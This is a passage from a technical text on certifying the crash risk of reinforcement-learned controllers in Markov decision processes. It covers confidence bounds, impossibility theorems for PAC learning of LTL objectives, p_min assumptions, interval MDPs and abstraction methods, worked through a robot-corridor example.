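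An **end component** is a set of states and actions within which a controller can stay for ever and travel from any state to any other. Suppose the corridor starts with a loading bay of three cells, where the robot can drive slowly in both directions without risk of crashing. It sometimes slips and stays put, but if it keeps heading for an exit, it gets there with probability one, however likely slips are. All three cells therefore have the same maximum probability of reaching the goal, and the analyst can merge them into one state and estimate transition probabilities only for the actions that leave the bay.

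Merging end components made no difference on most of the benchmarks, because they had no end components with more than one state, but it saved a factor of about 1.6 on a model of a Mars rover. Merging requires knowing which transitions are possible. It also concerns the value of the best controller, whereas the value of a particular learned controller can differ from cell to cell, because that controller might drive back and forth in the bay for ever.

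The largest reductions in sample size came from fixing the goal first and then simplifying everything that cannot affect the probability of reaching it. This cut the calculated worst-case number of samples needed to learn the relevant transitions by a factor of about 91 on average and nearly 1,600 at most. When no specific goal was known, all the improvements together cut the number by a factor of 1.75.

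### How much of the cost is unavoidable

For a single rare event, there is a simple lower limit on the data. If a test accepts every robot that completes N visits without a crash, it accepts a robot with a crash probability of 0.01 at least 0.99ᴺ of the time. To keep this below 5%, N must be at least 299, whatever statistical method the analyst uses. The table shows how many crash-free visits various methods require before they put the crash probability below 0.01 with 95% confidence:

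| Method | Crash-free visits | Valid after every visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one planned look | 14,979 | No |
| Exact one-sided limit, one planned look | 299 | No |
| Likelihood-ratio test, uniform prior | 984 | Yes |
| Likelihood-ratio test, constant forecast of 0.002 | 373 | Yes |

Hoeffding's inequality requires 50 times the minimum number of visits, and all of that excess is avoidable. Checking the data after every visit adds far fewer visits, and how many depends on the forecast. A uniform prior gives a crash probability of one half the same weight as a very small one, so the test loses much of its power when the robot rarely crashes. An analyst who expects about two crashes in 1,000 visits can use 0.002 as the forecast throughout. A robot with no crashes then passes after 373 visits and a robot with one crash after 574, compared with 299 and 473 for tests with exactly those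 numbers of visits fixed in advance. If the expectation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the test takes longer.

Under any method, sample sizes still grow with 1/ε² when the probability is moderate, and with ln(1/δ). By the law of the iterated logarithm, any interval that is valid at every visit count must also be wider than a fixed-sample interval by a factor that grows like √(ln ln N), which is small at any realistic sample size.

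The methods in this section don't remove one large source of conservatism. The corridor's upper bound of 0.43, compared with 0.148 from the normal approximation, allows for all cells simultaneously being as dangerous as their intervals permit. Confidence sequences don't change this, and the value test removes the effect among the outcomes of one state-action pair but not between cells. The conservatism comes from modeling each pair's uncertainty separately, so tighter statistics for each pair can reduce it but not eliminate it.

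## Transitions never seen and infinite horizons

Better intervals for the transition probabilities give better bounds on a controller's value only if small errors in the probabilities cause small errors in the value. This can fail over an infinite horizon. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin tossed until it shows heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any probability above zero on each toss, but 0 if heads is impossible.

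Suppose the first 1,000 tosses are all tails. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit for the probability of heads is 0.003, as it was for the robot with 1,000 crash-free visits. This interval is narrow, but it contains both zero and positive values, so the probability of ever seeing heads could still be either 0 or 1. Further tails lower the limit but never exclude every positive value. A single head would settle the question by proving that heads is possible.

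A robot that drives around its loading bay indefinitely poses the same problem. If it has crashed once from an action that its controller keeps repeating, the controller will eventually cause a crash with probability 1. But no crash-free record, however long, shows that the robot will never crash. This is true even if the robot has tried the action thousands of times, unlike the case where the operator never chose the action.

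Crossing the corridor is easier to analyse because the robot soon leaves. It needs about 11 attempts to cross ten cells, so an unseen danger with a probability of at most 0.003 per attempt adds at most about 0.033 to the crash risk. The difficulty arises when a controller can keep the robot in the same set of states indefinitely.

### Finite horizons and discounting

The jump from 0 to 1 disappears if the customer asks only about the next 100 tosses. If heads has probability q, the chance of at least one head is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which is at most 100q. At 95% confidence, this chance is at most 0.26 after 1,000 tails in a row and at most 0.01 after about 29,800.

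Discounting has a similar effect. If a first head on toss t counts as γᵗ instead of 1, the expected value is qγ/(1 − γ(1 − q)), which falls smoothly to zero as q approaches zero. For γ = 0.99, the expected value is at most 0.23 after 1,000 tails. The jump returns as γ approaches 1, because distant tosses then count almost as much as early ones.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call an objective robust if a controller that is optimal for a sufficiently accurate model is always nearly optimal for the true MDP. Discounted rewards are robust by Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma, but safety objectives are not. In one example, lowering two transition probabilities from 1 to slightly below 1 changes which action is best. However small the change, the controller that is optimal for the altered model has no chance of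 staying safe in the original MDP.

### The impossibility theorems

Researchers often state requirements for a controller in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A formula is finitary if, after some fixed number of steps, every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. "No crash in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "never crash" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

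*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that PAC learning is possible for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary. PAC learning here requires an algorithm that, in every finite MDP and with probability at least 1 − δ, finds a controller whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. For non-finitary formulas, this is impossible even if the algorithm can sample any state-action pair at will.

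The proof compares two MDPs in which a robot waits in a state with two actions. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, action 2 leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The second MDP swaps the two actions. In either MDP, repeating the correct action forever reaches the goal with probability 1.

If every sampled transition leaves the robot in place, the data do not reveal which MDP it is in. For small ε, any algorithm then fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two. Such uninformative data have probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ after N samples, so the overall probability of failure in that MDP is at least half of this. Keeping it below δ requires

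N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 samples if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions are the same in both cases, so no function of the permitted quantities, polynomial or otherwise, can bound N.

To extend the result, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a repeating behaviour whose verdict can still change at any time. For example, a robot satisfies "never crash" if it drives around safely for ever, but it could still crash at any later step. They label the states of the two MDPs so that the waiting robot repeats this behaviour and satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal. The lower bound on N therefore applies to every non-finitary formula. For finitary formulas, they reduce the problem to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

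Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety objectives. Their example amounts to a robot that can wait in bay A or move permanently to bay B. In the first MDP, bay A is safe and every step in bay B carries a small crash probability η. In the second, bay A carries this risk and bay B is safe. A controller within ε < 1/2 of the best in the first MDP must stay in bay A forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In the second MDP, the same controller crashes with at least that probability, although moving to bay B would have been safe. Therefore, no controller is nearly optimal in both.

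Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with probability at least 0.9, to output at most N controllers that are not nearly optimal. We can make η so small that the first 2N + 1 samples contain no crash with probability at least 0.9. For N = 1 million, η = 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough. In each MDP, there is then a probability of at least 0.8 that the algorithm stays within this limit and the first 2N + 1 samples contain no crash.

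If the algorithm runs in a third MDP, where both bays are safe, crash-free data are at least as likely as in the first two. Therefore, with probability at least 0.8, at most N of its first 2N + 1 controllers are bad for the first MDP, and the same bound holds for the second. These two probabilities add up to more than 1, so both events must sometimes happen together. At most 2N of the controllers are then bad for either MDP, so at least one is nearly optimal in both, which is impossible.

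The proofs of both theorems rely on choosing the rare transition after the algorithm's sample size is fixed. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice and suggest that realistic MDPs may have structure that makes learning easier. Yang and colleagues tested several of these algorithms on their own examples and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell. A developer may accept this limitation while training a controller, but a safety certificate must cover dangers too rare to have appeared in the data.

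Under the theorems, an algorithm can still report whatever interval its data support, but after 1,000 tosses that all land tails, the interval for the probability of ever seeing heads runs from 0 to 1.

### Knowing which transitions are possible

In the grey-box setting, the analyst knows whether the coin can land heads without tossing it. In an MDP, knowing which transitions are possible lets the analyst correctly identify the end components, and therefore where the robot can stay forever.

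Knowing which transitions are possible does not bound the sample size in advance. Suppose the robot leaves a waiting state with a probability of one in a million per step, sometimes for the goal and sometimes for a crash, and the analyst knows that both are possible. The value is the share of exits that lead to the goal, so the analyst must observe exits to estimate it. As in Kearns and Singh's example of a rare move, no number of visits fixed beforehand is enough for every exit probability. With enough data, though, the interval for the value narrows, and the analyst can see when this has happened.

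### Knowing a lower bound on the probabilities

Work in the black-box setting usually assumes a known lower bound, p_min, on the non-zero transition probabilities. Suppose p_min is 0.001. The probability that an outcome with exactly this probability never occurs in n visits is 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. After that many visits, the analyst can therefore declare a given unseen outcome impossible with an error probability of just under 5%.

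Without the p_min assumption, the same visits show only that the outcome's probability is below about 0.001. The data exclude larger values and the assumption excludes everything between 0 and 0.001, which leaves only 0. The conclusion that the robot will never crash therefore depends on the assumption as much as on the data. If the true probability is 0.0001, the robot has a 74% chance of never seeing the outcome in 2,995 visits. The required number of visits is roughly proportional to 1/p_min, so a p_min of one in a million raises it to about 3 million for each state-action pair.

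Ashok and colleagues use this test to decide when a simulated run is stuck. They end a run if it returns to a state it has already visited, the observed transitions form an end component around that state, and the counts for all actions that stay inside are high enough to rule out a missed exit. Since a state-action pair can have at most 1/p_min outcomes, they divide δ by the number of pairs and multiply it by p_min to get the error allowance for each transition. For a corridor with 20 pairs, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this requires 12,893 visits per pair. More visits are needed if δ is also divided among repeated checks.

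Once the algorithm has identified the dead ends, it can tighten its bounds with few samples. In one example, an action tried five times leads to the goal once and to a dead end four times. With an allowed error probability of 0.1, the lower bound on the dead end's probability is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the chance of reaching the goal is at most 0.68.

Ashok and colleagues call their main setting a black box, although their algorithm knows p_min. The remaining probability, 0.68 in this example, could belong to an outcome that has never occurred, so the algorithm counts it as certain success for the upper bound and certain failure for the lower. In their grey-box version, the algorithm also knows how many outcomes each pair has. Once it has seen them all, it needs no test for missed exits and can use the best and worst of the known outcomes instead. The table shows the width of the interval for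 the value after 30 minutes on five of their benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States | Grey box | Black box with p_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.00058 | 0.0086 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.0586 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.00945 | 0.171 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 0 | 1 |

The grey-box interval was narrower than 0.01 on all 11 MDPs tested. The black-box interval was that narrow on only two, and on two others it still ran from 0 to 1.

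Knowing p_min makes it possible to bound the sample size in advance, but the bound is too large to use. Ashok and colleagues prove that their algorithm can reach any chosen ε and δ, with a schedule they describe as infeasible. The bound is so large because the only route to the goal may require as many unlikely steps in a row as there are states. Budde and colleagues meet the same problem with expected rewards. For a chain of five states with p_min = 0.05, their bound requires following runs for more than 10⁸ blocks of five steps.

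### Knowing how long to wait

Another possible assumption is that the mixing time is known. This is roughly the number of steps a process needs to settle into its long-run behaviour, so an analyst who knows it can tell when a finite run is representative. Ashok and colleagues describe an algorithm published by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu in 2014 whose sample size is polynomial in the mixing time. The algorithm also requires the number of states and the ability to restart simulations from states other than the initial one. The mixing time can grow exponentially with the size of the MDP, and calculating it is at least as hard as the original problem.

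Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) gave a PAC algorithm for LTL and the larger class of omega-regular objectives. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) lists their algorithm among the methods that depend on mixing time. Perez and colleagues call the relevant quantity the ε-recurrence time, a measure of how quickly a controller's runs come to satisfy the objective. Kueffner and colleagues dispute their proof, among others, because of how it uses δ.

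Palasamudram and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Svoboda and others that assumes a bound on the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target among the runs that reach it. By Markov's inequality, if this average is at most D, at most a fraction ε of the successful runs take longer than D/ε steps. The analyst can therefore stop every run after D/ε steps and underestimate the probability of reaching the target by at most ε. With D = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 100,000 steps.

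An engineer may be able to use the length of the route and the robot's speed to justify such a bound for reaching a goal. For a crash, the bound would mean that any crashes tend to happen early. A component that fails after years of use violates this assumption.

### Learning with no such knowledge

Many researchers have trained controllers to satisfy LTL formulas by translating the formulas into discounted rewards. Suppose a robot can take a risky route, which reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a crash. It can also wait for a lift that arrives with probability 0.01 at each step and always takes it to the goal. Waiting is better because it succeeds with probability 1. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about 0.50 for waiting and 0.89 for the risky route.

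Waiting has the higher discounted value only if γ exceeds 0.9989. If the lift arrives with probability 0.0001, γ must exceed 0.999988. How large γ must be therefore depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and Alur and colleagues found the same dependence in several published translations. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) classifies such objectives as "LTL-in-the-limit" because they match the original formula only in a limit that the settings never reach.

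Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges to the optimal value for every LTL formula. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues gave the first such algorithm in 2024. It translates the formula into a long-run average reward and solves a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. The learned controllers' values converge to the optimal value, but with no bound on how long this takes.

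Palasamudram and colleagues instead guess p_min. In stage k, their guess is 1/2ᵏ, and the algorithm looks for a controller within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with an error probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. It simulates runs, estimates the transition probabilities and merges the end components that pass the test for missed exits. It then calculates bounds on the values and selects a controller. In the next stage it mostly follows this controller but sometimes takes a random action, so that every reachable transition can still appear.

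Their proof first shows that, because the guesses keep halving, one eventually falls to the true p_min or below, and the PAC guarantee holds from then on. If p_min is 0.001, this happens in stage 10, where the guess is 1/1024. A finite MDP also has finitely many controllers with one fixed action per state, so there is a positive gap between their best value and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any such controller within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be optimal.

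The last step of the proof adds up the error probabilities of all later stages. The sum is finite, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and every controller selected from some stage onwards is optimal. This is stronger than convergence of the values, which would allow every controller to be slightly suboptimal.

The worst-case sample sizes in the proof are enormous. For an MDP with 11 states, two actions and all probabilities in whole hundredths, the bound on the gap is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸, and 1/2ᵏ does not fall that low until stage 359. If one action in ten is random, then in stage 10 the proof also allows for a transition that appears in only about one in 10⁴⁷ runs. The software uses practical adjustments instead of these sample sizes.

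With those adjustments, Palasamudram and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine benchmarks. The success rate of the selected controllers settled at a median of stage 2. In a model of the dining philosophers, a standard problem about sharing resources, the bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm thus found a good controller long before the bounds provided evidence of its quality. One of the nine benchmarks is a weak test of learning because its best possible success rate is 0, so every controller is optimal.

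Even when the bounds have converged, the user cannot tell whether the reliable stage has arrived. Suppose the robot drives around a bay where each step causes a crash with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. In stage 10, a test for missed exits with an error allowance of 1/1024 requires 7,095 visits. The robot has a 99.3% chance of completing them without a crash. If the algorithm then treats the bay as closed, both its bounds on the probability of an eventual crash can be 0, although the true probability is 1.

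The guarantee for this robot begins in stage 20, but the user cannot recognise that stage without knowing p_min. A newly observed rare transition can suggest that the current guess is too high, but the user cannot conclude from seeing none that the guess is low enough.

### Bounds that are valid on one side

Budde and colleagues define a guarantee between PAC and consistency, which they call "limit-PAC". A limit-PAC lower bound is below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ at every fixed sample size. For every ε, it also comes within ε of the true value once the sample is large enough, but the user does not know how large that is.

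They developed it for expected rewards with no known upper limit. Their method replaces the largest rewards from k simulated runs with 0, then averages all k values. It replaces a share of √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)), or about 30 of 500 runs for δ = 0.05. This share shrinks as k grows, so the bound approaches the true average. The bound is valid because the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of rewards can differ from the true one. For the small chain with a rare, large reward, where the normal interval's coverage was 39%, this bound would often be far too low but would exceed the true value at most 5% of the time.

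A limit-PAC bound may be uninformative at first, but its error rate is controlled from the start. By contrast, the early bounds from Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm may be wrong in either direction with high probability.

An analyst can bound the probability of reaching a goal in the same way without knowing p_min. The share of runs that reach the goal within a fixed number of steps gives a valid lower confidence limit for the probability of ever reaching it. More and longer runs bring this limit closer to the true probability. The method also gives a lower bound on the probability of a crash, but the customer needs an upper bound.

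Changing the requirement can help. If success means crossing the corridor and parking, a lower bound on the probability of success gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, including runs that never finish. For a robot that has to operate continuously, the analyst can treat the number of steps before the first crash as the reward and give a lower bound on its average.

### Where a value for p_min could come from

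Ashok and colleagues consider p_min a light assumption in many realistic cases and give two examples. In chemical reaction systems, researchers typically know bounds on the reaction rates. The probability that a particular reaction happens next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so these bounds give a p_min if the numbers of molecules are also bounded. The second example is a model written in the language of the model checker PRISM, where the probabilities appear in the text, so an analyst can read off the smallest one without building the full state space, which may be too large to store.

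The second example shows that p_min is easiest to obtain when someone has already written down the source of the randomness, as in a simulator or a randomised network protocol. But a value read from the robot's simulator applies only to the simulator, since the real corridor may contain a patch of oil that the programmer left out.

Physics sets no general lower limit on the probability that the real robot slips, has a sensor fault or breaks a wheel. The choice of states can also create arbitrarily small probabilities. If braking distance varies continuously and the analyst divides the floor into cells, the probability that the robot stops in a distant cell may be one in a billion. The smallest frequency in the data cannot replace p_min, because it does not bound the probability of outcomes that have not occurred.

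An engineer can still choose a cut-off, such as one in a million, and exclude rarer outcomes from the analysis. The certificate then depends on that exclusion, so the customer should be able to see it. For a fixed service life, the engineer can instead include the possible crashes in the bound. About 3 million crash-free visits to a state-action pair are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its crash probability is below one in a million. If the robot then repeats that action 100,000 times, the total crash risk is at most about 0.095, with no assumption about p_min.

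## From transition intervals to a safety certificate for a learned controller

The limit of 0.095 on the crash risk of 100,000 identical steps took one line of arithmetic, but a controller that moves through many states needs a more general method. Every state-action pair has its own intervals, and the controller's choices determine how much each interval matters. The analyst first uses the visit counts to compute an interval for every transition probability. These intervals define an interval MDP, the set of all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within them. A model checker then computes the controller's worst value over this set. The certificate is a statement that the true value is no worse than this.

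Suilen and colleagues describe the computation as a game in which the controller picks an action and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the transition probabilities from the intervals to make the result as bad as possible.

### One robust backup

Suppose an action leads to one of three states. The robot is certain to reach its goal from the first, reaches it with probability 0.5 from the second, and cannot reach it from the third. The observed shares are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so the plug-in value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.875. The intervals around these shares are [0.7, 0.9], [0.05, 0.2] and [0.01, 0.1].

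To find the worst case, the model checker first gives each outcome its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24 to distribute. The dead end has the lowest value, so the checker adds as much there as the interval allows, which is 0.09. The remaining 0.15 goes to the second state, bringing it to its upper limit of 0.2, and the first state stays at 0.7. Distributing the 0.24 in the opposite order gives the best case.

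| | Value 1 | Value 0.5 | Value 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.800 |
| Plug-in | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Best case | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.945 |

Multiplying each value by its lower limit would give only 0.725. That is too pessimistic, because the three probabilities have to sum to one.

Robust value iteration repeats this calculation, called a backup, for every state until the values settle. For the probability of reaching a goal, the value is 1 at the goal and elsewhere satisfies

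V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over allowed distributions p of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ]

This finds the controller with the best worst case. To check an already trained controller, the analyst drops the maximum over actions and uses the action the controller picks. If the value is a crash probability, the worst case shifts probability toward the outcomes with the highest values instead of the lowest.

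In the usual version of the game, nature may choose different transition probabilities each time the robot returns to the same state-action pair. The real probabilities are fixed, so this extra freedom can make the bound more conservative but cannot invalidate it.

Value iteration can understate crash risk if it stops when the values change only slightly between sweeps. Suppose a robot runs indefinitely and crashes with probability 0.001 at each step, so its eventual crash probability is 1. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 0.001 after the first sweep and 0.001999 after the second. A program that stops when the change is less than 0.001 would therefore report a risk of 0.001999. To get an upper limit on crash risk, the values must approach the answer from above, or the mission must have a fixed length so that the calculation ends after a known number of sweeps.

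### A 50-step mission

Suppose each mission consists of 50 repetitions of one action, which the robot has taken 1,000 times without a crash. The plug-in crash risk of the mission is 0. The exact one-sided 95% limit on the crash probability per step is 0.00299, and nature always picks this limit. If V(k) is the worst-case probability of a crash within k steps, then V(0) = 0 and

V(k + 1) = 0.00299 + (1 − 0.00299)·V(k)

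This gives 0.003 after one step, 0.030 after ten and 0.139 after 50. The 95% bound on the mission's crash risk is therefore 13.9%.

If the customer requires a crash risk of at most 1%, the limit per step must be no higher than 0.000201. This takes 14,904 visits without a crash. The number of visits grows in proportion to mission length, so a mission of 500 steps needs about 149,000.

The bound is weaker if the mission passes through 50 different state-action pairs once each. The analyst must then divide the 5% error allowance among the pairs. With 1,000 crash-free visits to each pair, the data contain 50,000 visits in total, but the bound on the mission's crash risk rises to 29.2%, because it assumes that every pair's crash probability is at its upper limit. Certifying a mission crash risk of at most 1% takes 34,366 crash-free visits to each pair.

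### What the confidence refers to

A certificate contains two probabilities. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, define the goal as finding a controller for which

P over data sets { P over runs (the controller meets the requirement) ≥ ρ } ≥ 1 − β

The inner probability is taken over future runs of the system under the chosen controller and the outer one over the data, with β in the same role as δ. For the 50-step mission, the complete certificate could read: "If the robot is an MDP with these states, and its transition probabilities are the same as during the trials, this controller crashes in at most 13.9% of missions. The procedure used to calculate this limit gives a limit below the true risk for at most 5% of data sets."

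The 95% therefore describes the procedure. If a firm certifies 1,000 robots this way, on average no more than 50 of the limits will be too low. The 95% is not the share of missions that end safely, or the probability that this particular robot's crash risk is below 13.9%. Calculating that probability would require a prior. The certificate also doesn't bound how far off a limit can be in the remaining 5% of data sets.

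### Controllers trained on the same data

With probability at least 1 − δ, jointly valid intervals all contain the true transition probabilities. When they do, the worst-case value of every controller is a valid bound on its true value. Whether the intervals contain the true probabilities does not depend on the controller, so the guarantee still holds when a learning algorithm picks its controller from the same data.

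*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) states its guarantee for any given controller, with probability at least 1 − δ. Read literally, this would not cover a controller chosen after looking at the data, because the guarantee could fail on different data sets for different controllers. The proof gives a stronger result that does cover this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model lies in the uncertainty set, and whenever it does, the guarantee holds for all controllers at once.

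Suppose an algorithm tries 20 actions 100 times each and keeps the one with the fewest crashes, and every action has a true crash probability of 0.04. An action chosen in advance has only a 1.7% chance of no crashes in its 100 trials, but there is a 29% chance that at least one of the 20 has none. When that happens, the algorithm keeps an action with a plug-in risk of 0. The ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit for that action is 0.030, which is still below the true 0.04. If the analyst divides the 5% error probability among all 20 actions, the limit rises to 0.058 and covers the true value.

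Consistency alone does not give this protection. It does not limit the probability that a plug-in value is far too low at the current counts, and a search for the lowest estimated risk tends to select those values.

Covering every controller requires dividing δ among the transition probabilities, not among the controllers. The corridor has ten cells and two actions, so there are 1,024 controllers with one fixed action per cell, but only 60 transition probabilities. A corridor with 100 cells has about 10³⁰ such controllers and 600 transition probabilities. An engineer can also retrain the controller and calculate its bound from the same interval MDP without using up any more of δ. Adding new data, however, counts as another look and needs its own share of δ or a confidence sequence.

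The best-case values can show that no controller meets the requirement. If even the best controller in the most favourable MDP falls short, the analyst can conclude this with the same confidence and stop training.

### Comparison with the simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma relates transition errors to value errors without a worst-case computation for a particular model. It applies when every estimated transition probability is within α of the true one. The proof uses a cut-off b to divide the paths the robot could take over T steps into two groups.

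The first group contains every path with at least one transition whose probability is b or less. In a model with S states, the total probability of these paths is at most bST, so they contribute little to the value even if their estimates are poor. On all other paths, an error of α in a transition probability is a relative error of at most α/b, which grows to a factor of at most (1 + α/b)ᵀ over T steps. Kearns and Singh set b = √α, which keeps the error from both groups small. The error in the value is then of order √α × S × T × G, where G is the largest possible return. To keep it below ε, α must be of order (ε/(STG))².

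For the 50-step mission, the model has two states, driving and crashed. With ε = 0.01 and G = 1, the lemma requires a precision of order 10⁻⁸. The table compares this with cruder and finer ways to certify a crash risk of 1%:

| Method | Visits, none with a crash |
|---|---|
| Worst-case value with the exact limit | 14,904 |
| 50 times the exact limit per step | 14,978 |
| 50 times Hoeffding's limit per step | about 37 million |
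| Simulation lemma with Hoeffding's inequality | of order 10¹⁶ |

The second row bounds the crash risk over 50 steps by 50 times the risk per step. This is almost as good as the full calculation because the mission is simple and crashes are rare. The third row loses a factor of 2,500 by using Hoeffding's inequality for a crash count of zero.

Most of the remaining loss comes from the square in the lemma, which results from how the lemma handles rare transitions. Like other worst-case rates, the lemma must hold before any data are collected, so an analyst who wants a certificate has no reason to use it once an interval MDP is available.

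### Continuous systems

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and visit counts would nearly all be 0 or 1. Abstraction solves this by dividing the states into finitely many regions and treating each region as one state of an interval MDP. The chance of moving from one region to another depends on where the drone is in the first region, so the interval has to allow for this variation as well as sampling error.

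*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) assumes linear equations of motion with parameters in known ranges. The distribution of the noise, such as wind, is unknown, but the analyst can draw samples from it. For each region and action, the method calculates a box that contains every place the drone could end up without noise, for any starting point in the region and any allowed parameters. It then shifts the box by each noise sample. The share of shifted boxes that lie entirely inside a target region gives the lower limit of the transition probability, and the share that at least touch the region gives the upper limit, each with an allowance for sampling error.

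Suppose that, of 1,000 boxes, 850 lie inside the target region and 930 touch it. Clopper-Pearson limits at 95% confidence widen the range from 0.85–0.93 to about 0.826–0.945. More noise samples would remove most of this widening but not the original gap of 0.08, which comes from the size of the boxes. Smaller regions can reduce this gap, but they make the model larger.

A badly placed grid can also leave the interval MDP with no actions. An action is available in a cell only if the controller can carry it out from every point in that cell. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the points that can reach the centre of a given cell form a square offset from the grid by half a cell. No cell lies entirely inside such a square, so no action is available. Letting an action aim at either of two neighbouring cells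 solves this, but makes the outcome of each action less certain.

If the resulting bound is too weak, Badings and colleagues suggest refining the regions or drawing more noise samples and trying again. Their theorem covers only one pass. An analyst who repeats the procedure until the bound is good enough has to divide the error allowance among the passes, for the reason Kueffner and colleagues give when they criticize similar methods.

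Nazeri and colleagues use triples of a state, a control input and the resulting noisy next state, and don't need the equations of motion. They assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state or the input changes by a given amount and the noise stays the same. This lets them draw a box around each observed next state, large enough to contain the result of starting anywhere else in the region. They then count boxes as before.

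They tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach a parking area without hitting obstacles, with no time limit. The inputs are speed and steering angle, and noise affects both inputs and the resulting position. They used 200 million samples, a grid of 12 × 12 regions and 121 different inputs. The interval MDP had 144 states, 827 state-action pairs and 8,199 transitions, and took 72 minutes to build. Computing the best controller took less than a second. Splitting each region into nine sub-cells, each with its own choice of input, gave useful bounds, but they were vacuous without splitting.

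Nazeri and colleagues give each interval an error allowance of 0.05/10,000 and conclude that the whole model is correct with probability at least 0.95, because it has fewer than 10,000 transitions. This seems to undercount the intervals. Each transition combines the intervals of nine sub-cells, so there are 73,791 intervals, and the union bound then guarantees a probability of only 0.63.

The method also uses the same data to choose the most promising input for each sub-cell and action. To cover this choice, the intervals for all the candidates must hold jointly. With 1,296 sub-cells, 121 inputs and 145 possible successors, including one for leaving the grid, there are about 22.7 million intervals. By Hoeffding's formula, correcting this error by allowing for all of them would make the intervals only about a quarter wider. The actual confidence may also be well above 0.63, since the boxes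 are conservative.

Both abstraction methods certify the controller they construct. They do not automatically cover a separately trained neural network, because the control input it chooses may vary within a region in ways the intervals for the listed actions do not allow for. This is a restriction compared with a finite MDP, where jointly valid intervals cover any controller.

### Shared parameters

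It is often unrealistic to assume that every state-action pair is as bad as its interval allows. If all ten cells of the corridor have the same floor and the robot behaves the same way in each, there is only one crash probability to estimate. Schnitzer and colleagues describe pooling the counts of such transitions as an established method. Across the ten cells, with 200 fast drives in each, the robot crashed 20 times and advanced 1,800 times. Pooling these counts lowers the 95% bound on the crash risk over the corridor from 0.43 to about 0.16, close to the normal approximation's upper limit of 0.148.

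Pooling requires identical probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities that differ but depend on the same unknown quantities. In their main example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives is a weighted sum of the channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on the rover's position.

Suppose the rover uses only channel 1 at position A, only channel 2 at position B, and both with equal weight at position C. The data give an interval of 0.80 to 0.90 at A and 0.60 to 0.70 at B. The probability at C must then lie between 0.70 and 0.80, even if the rover has never been there. If the rover visits C and the data there give an interval of 0.78 to 0.90, the range narrows to 0.78 to 0.80. This raises the lower limit at A to 0.86 and the lower limit at B to 0.66.

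If the interval at C were 0.82 to 0.90 instead, no pair of reliabilities would fit all three intervals. Considering each interval separately would not reveal this conflict. When the assumed formulas are correct, such a conflict occurs with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat it as evidence that the formulas are wrong.

Computing the best controller against a nature that must use the same reliabilities everywhere is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of allowed models to make the problem manageable. One option is to let nature choose different reliabilities at each position, as long as each choice fits all the data. Another is to calculate the tightened interval for each distinct formula, as in the rover example, and then run ordinary robust value iteration. Enlarging the set gives nature more choices, so the bounds remain valid but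 become weaker.

Tests of these methods used six groups of benchmarks with up to 1.75 million states, 100,000 simulated runs and a confidence level of 99.9%. The reported bounds are substantially tighter than those from pooling alone. With these methods, the certificate depends on the assumed formulas as well as the data. If one cell of the corridor has a patch of oil, the pooled estimate is too low for that cell, and the bound is too optimistic for a controller that spends a lot of time there.

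### Intervals that include zero

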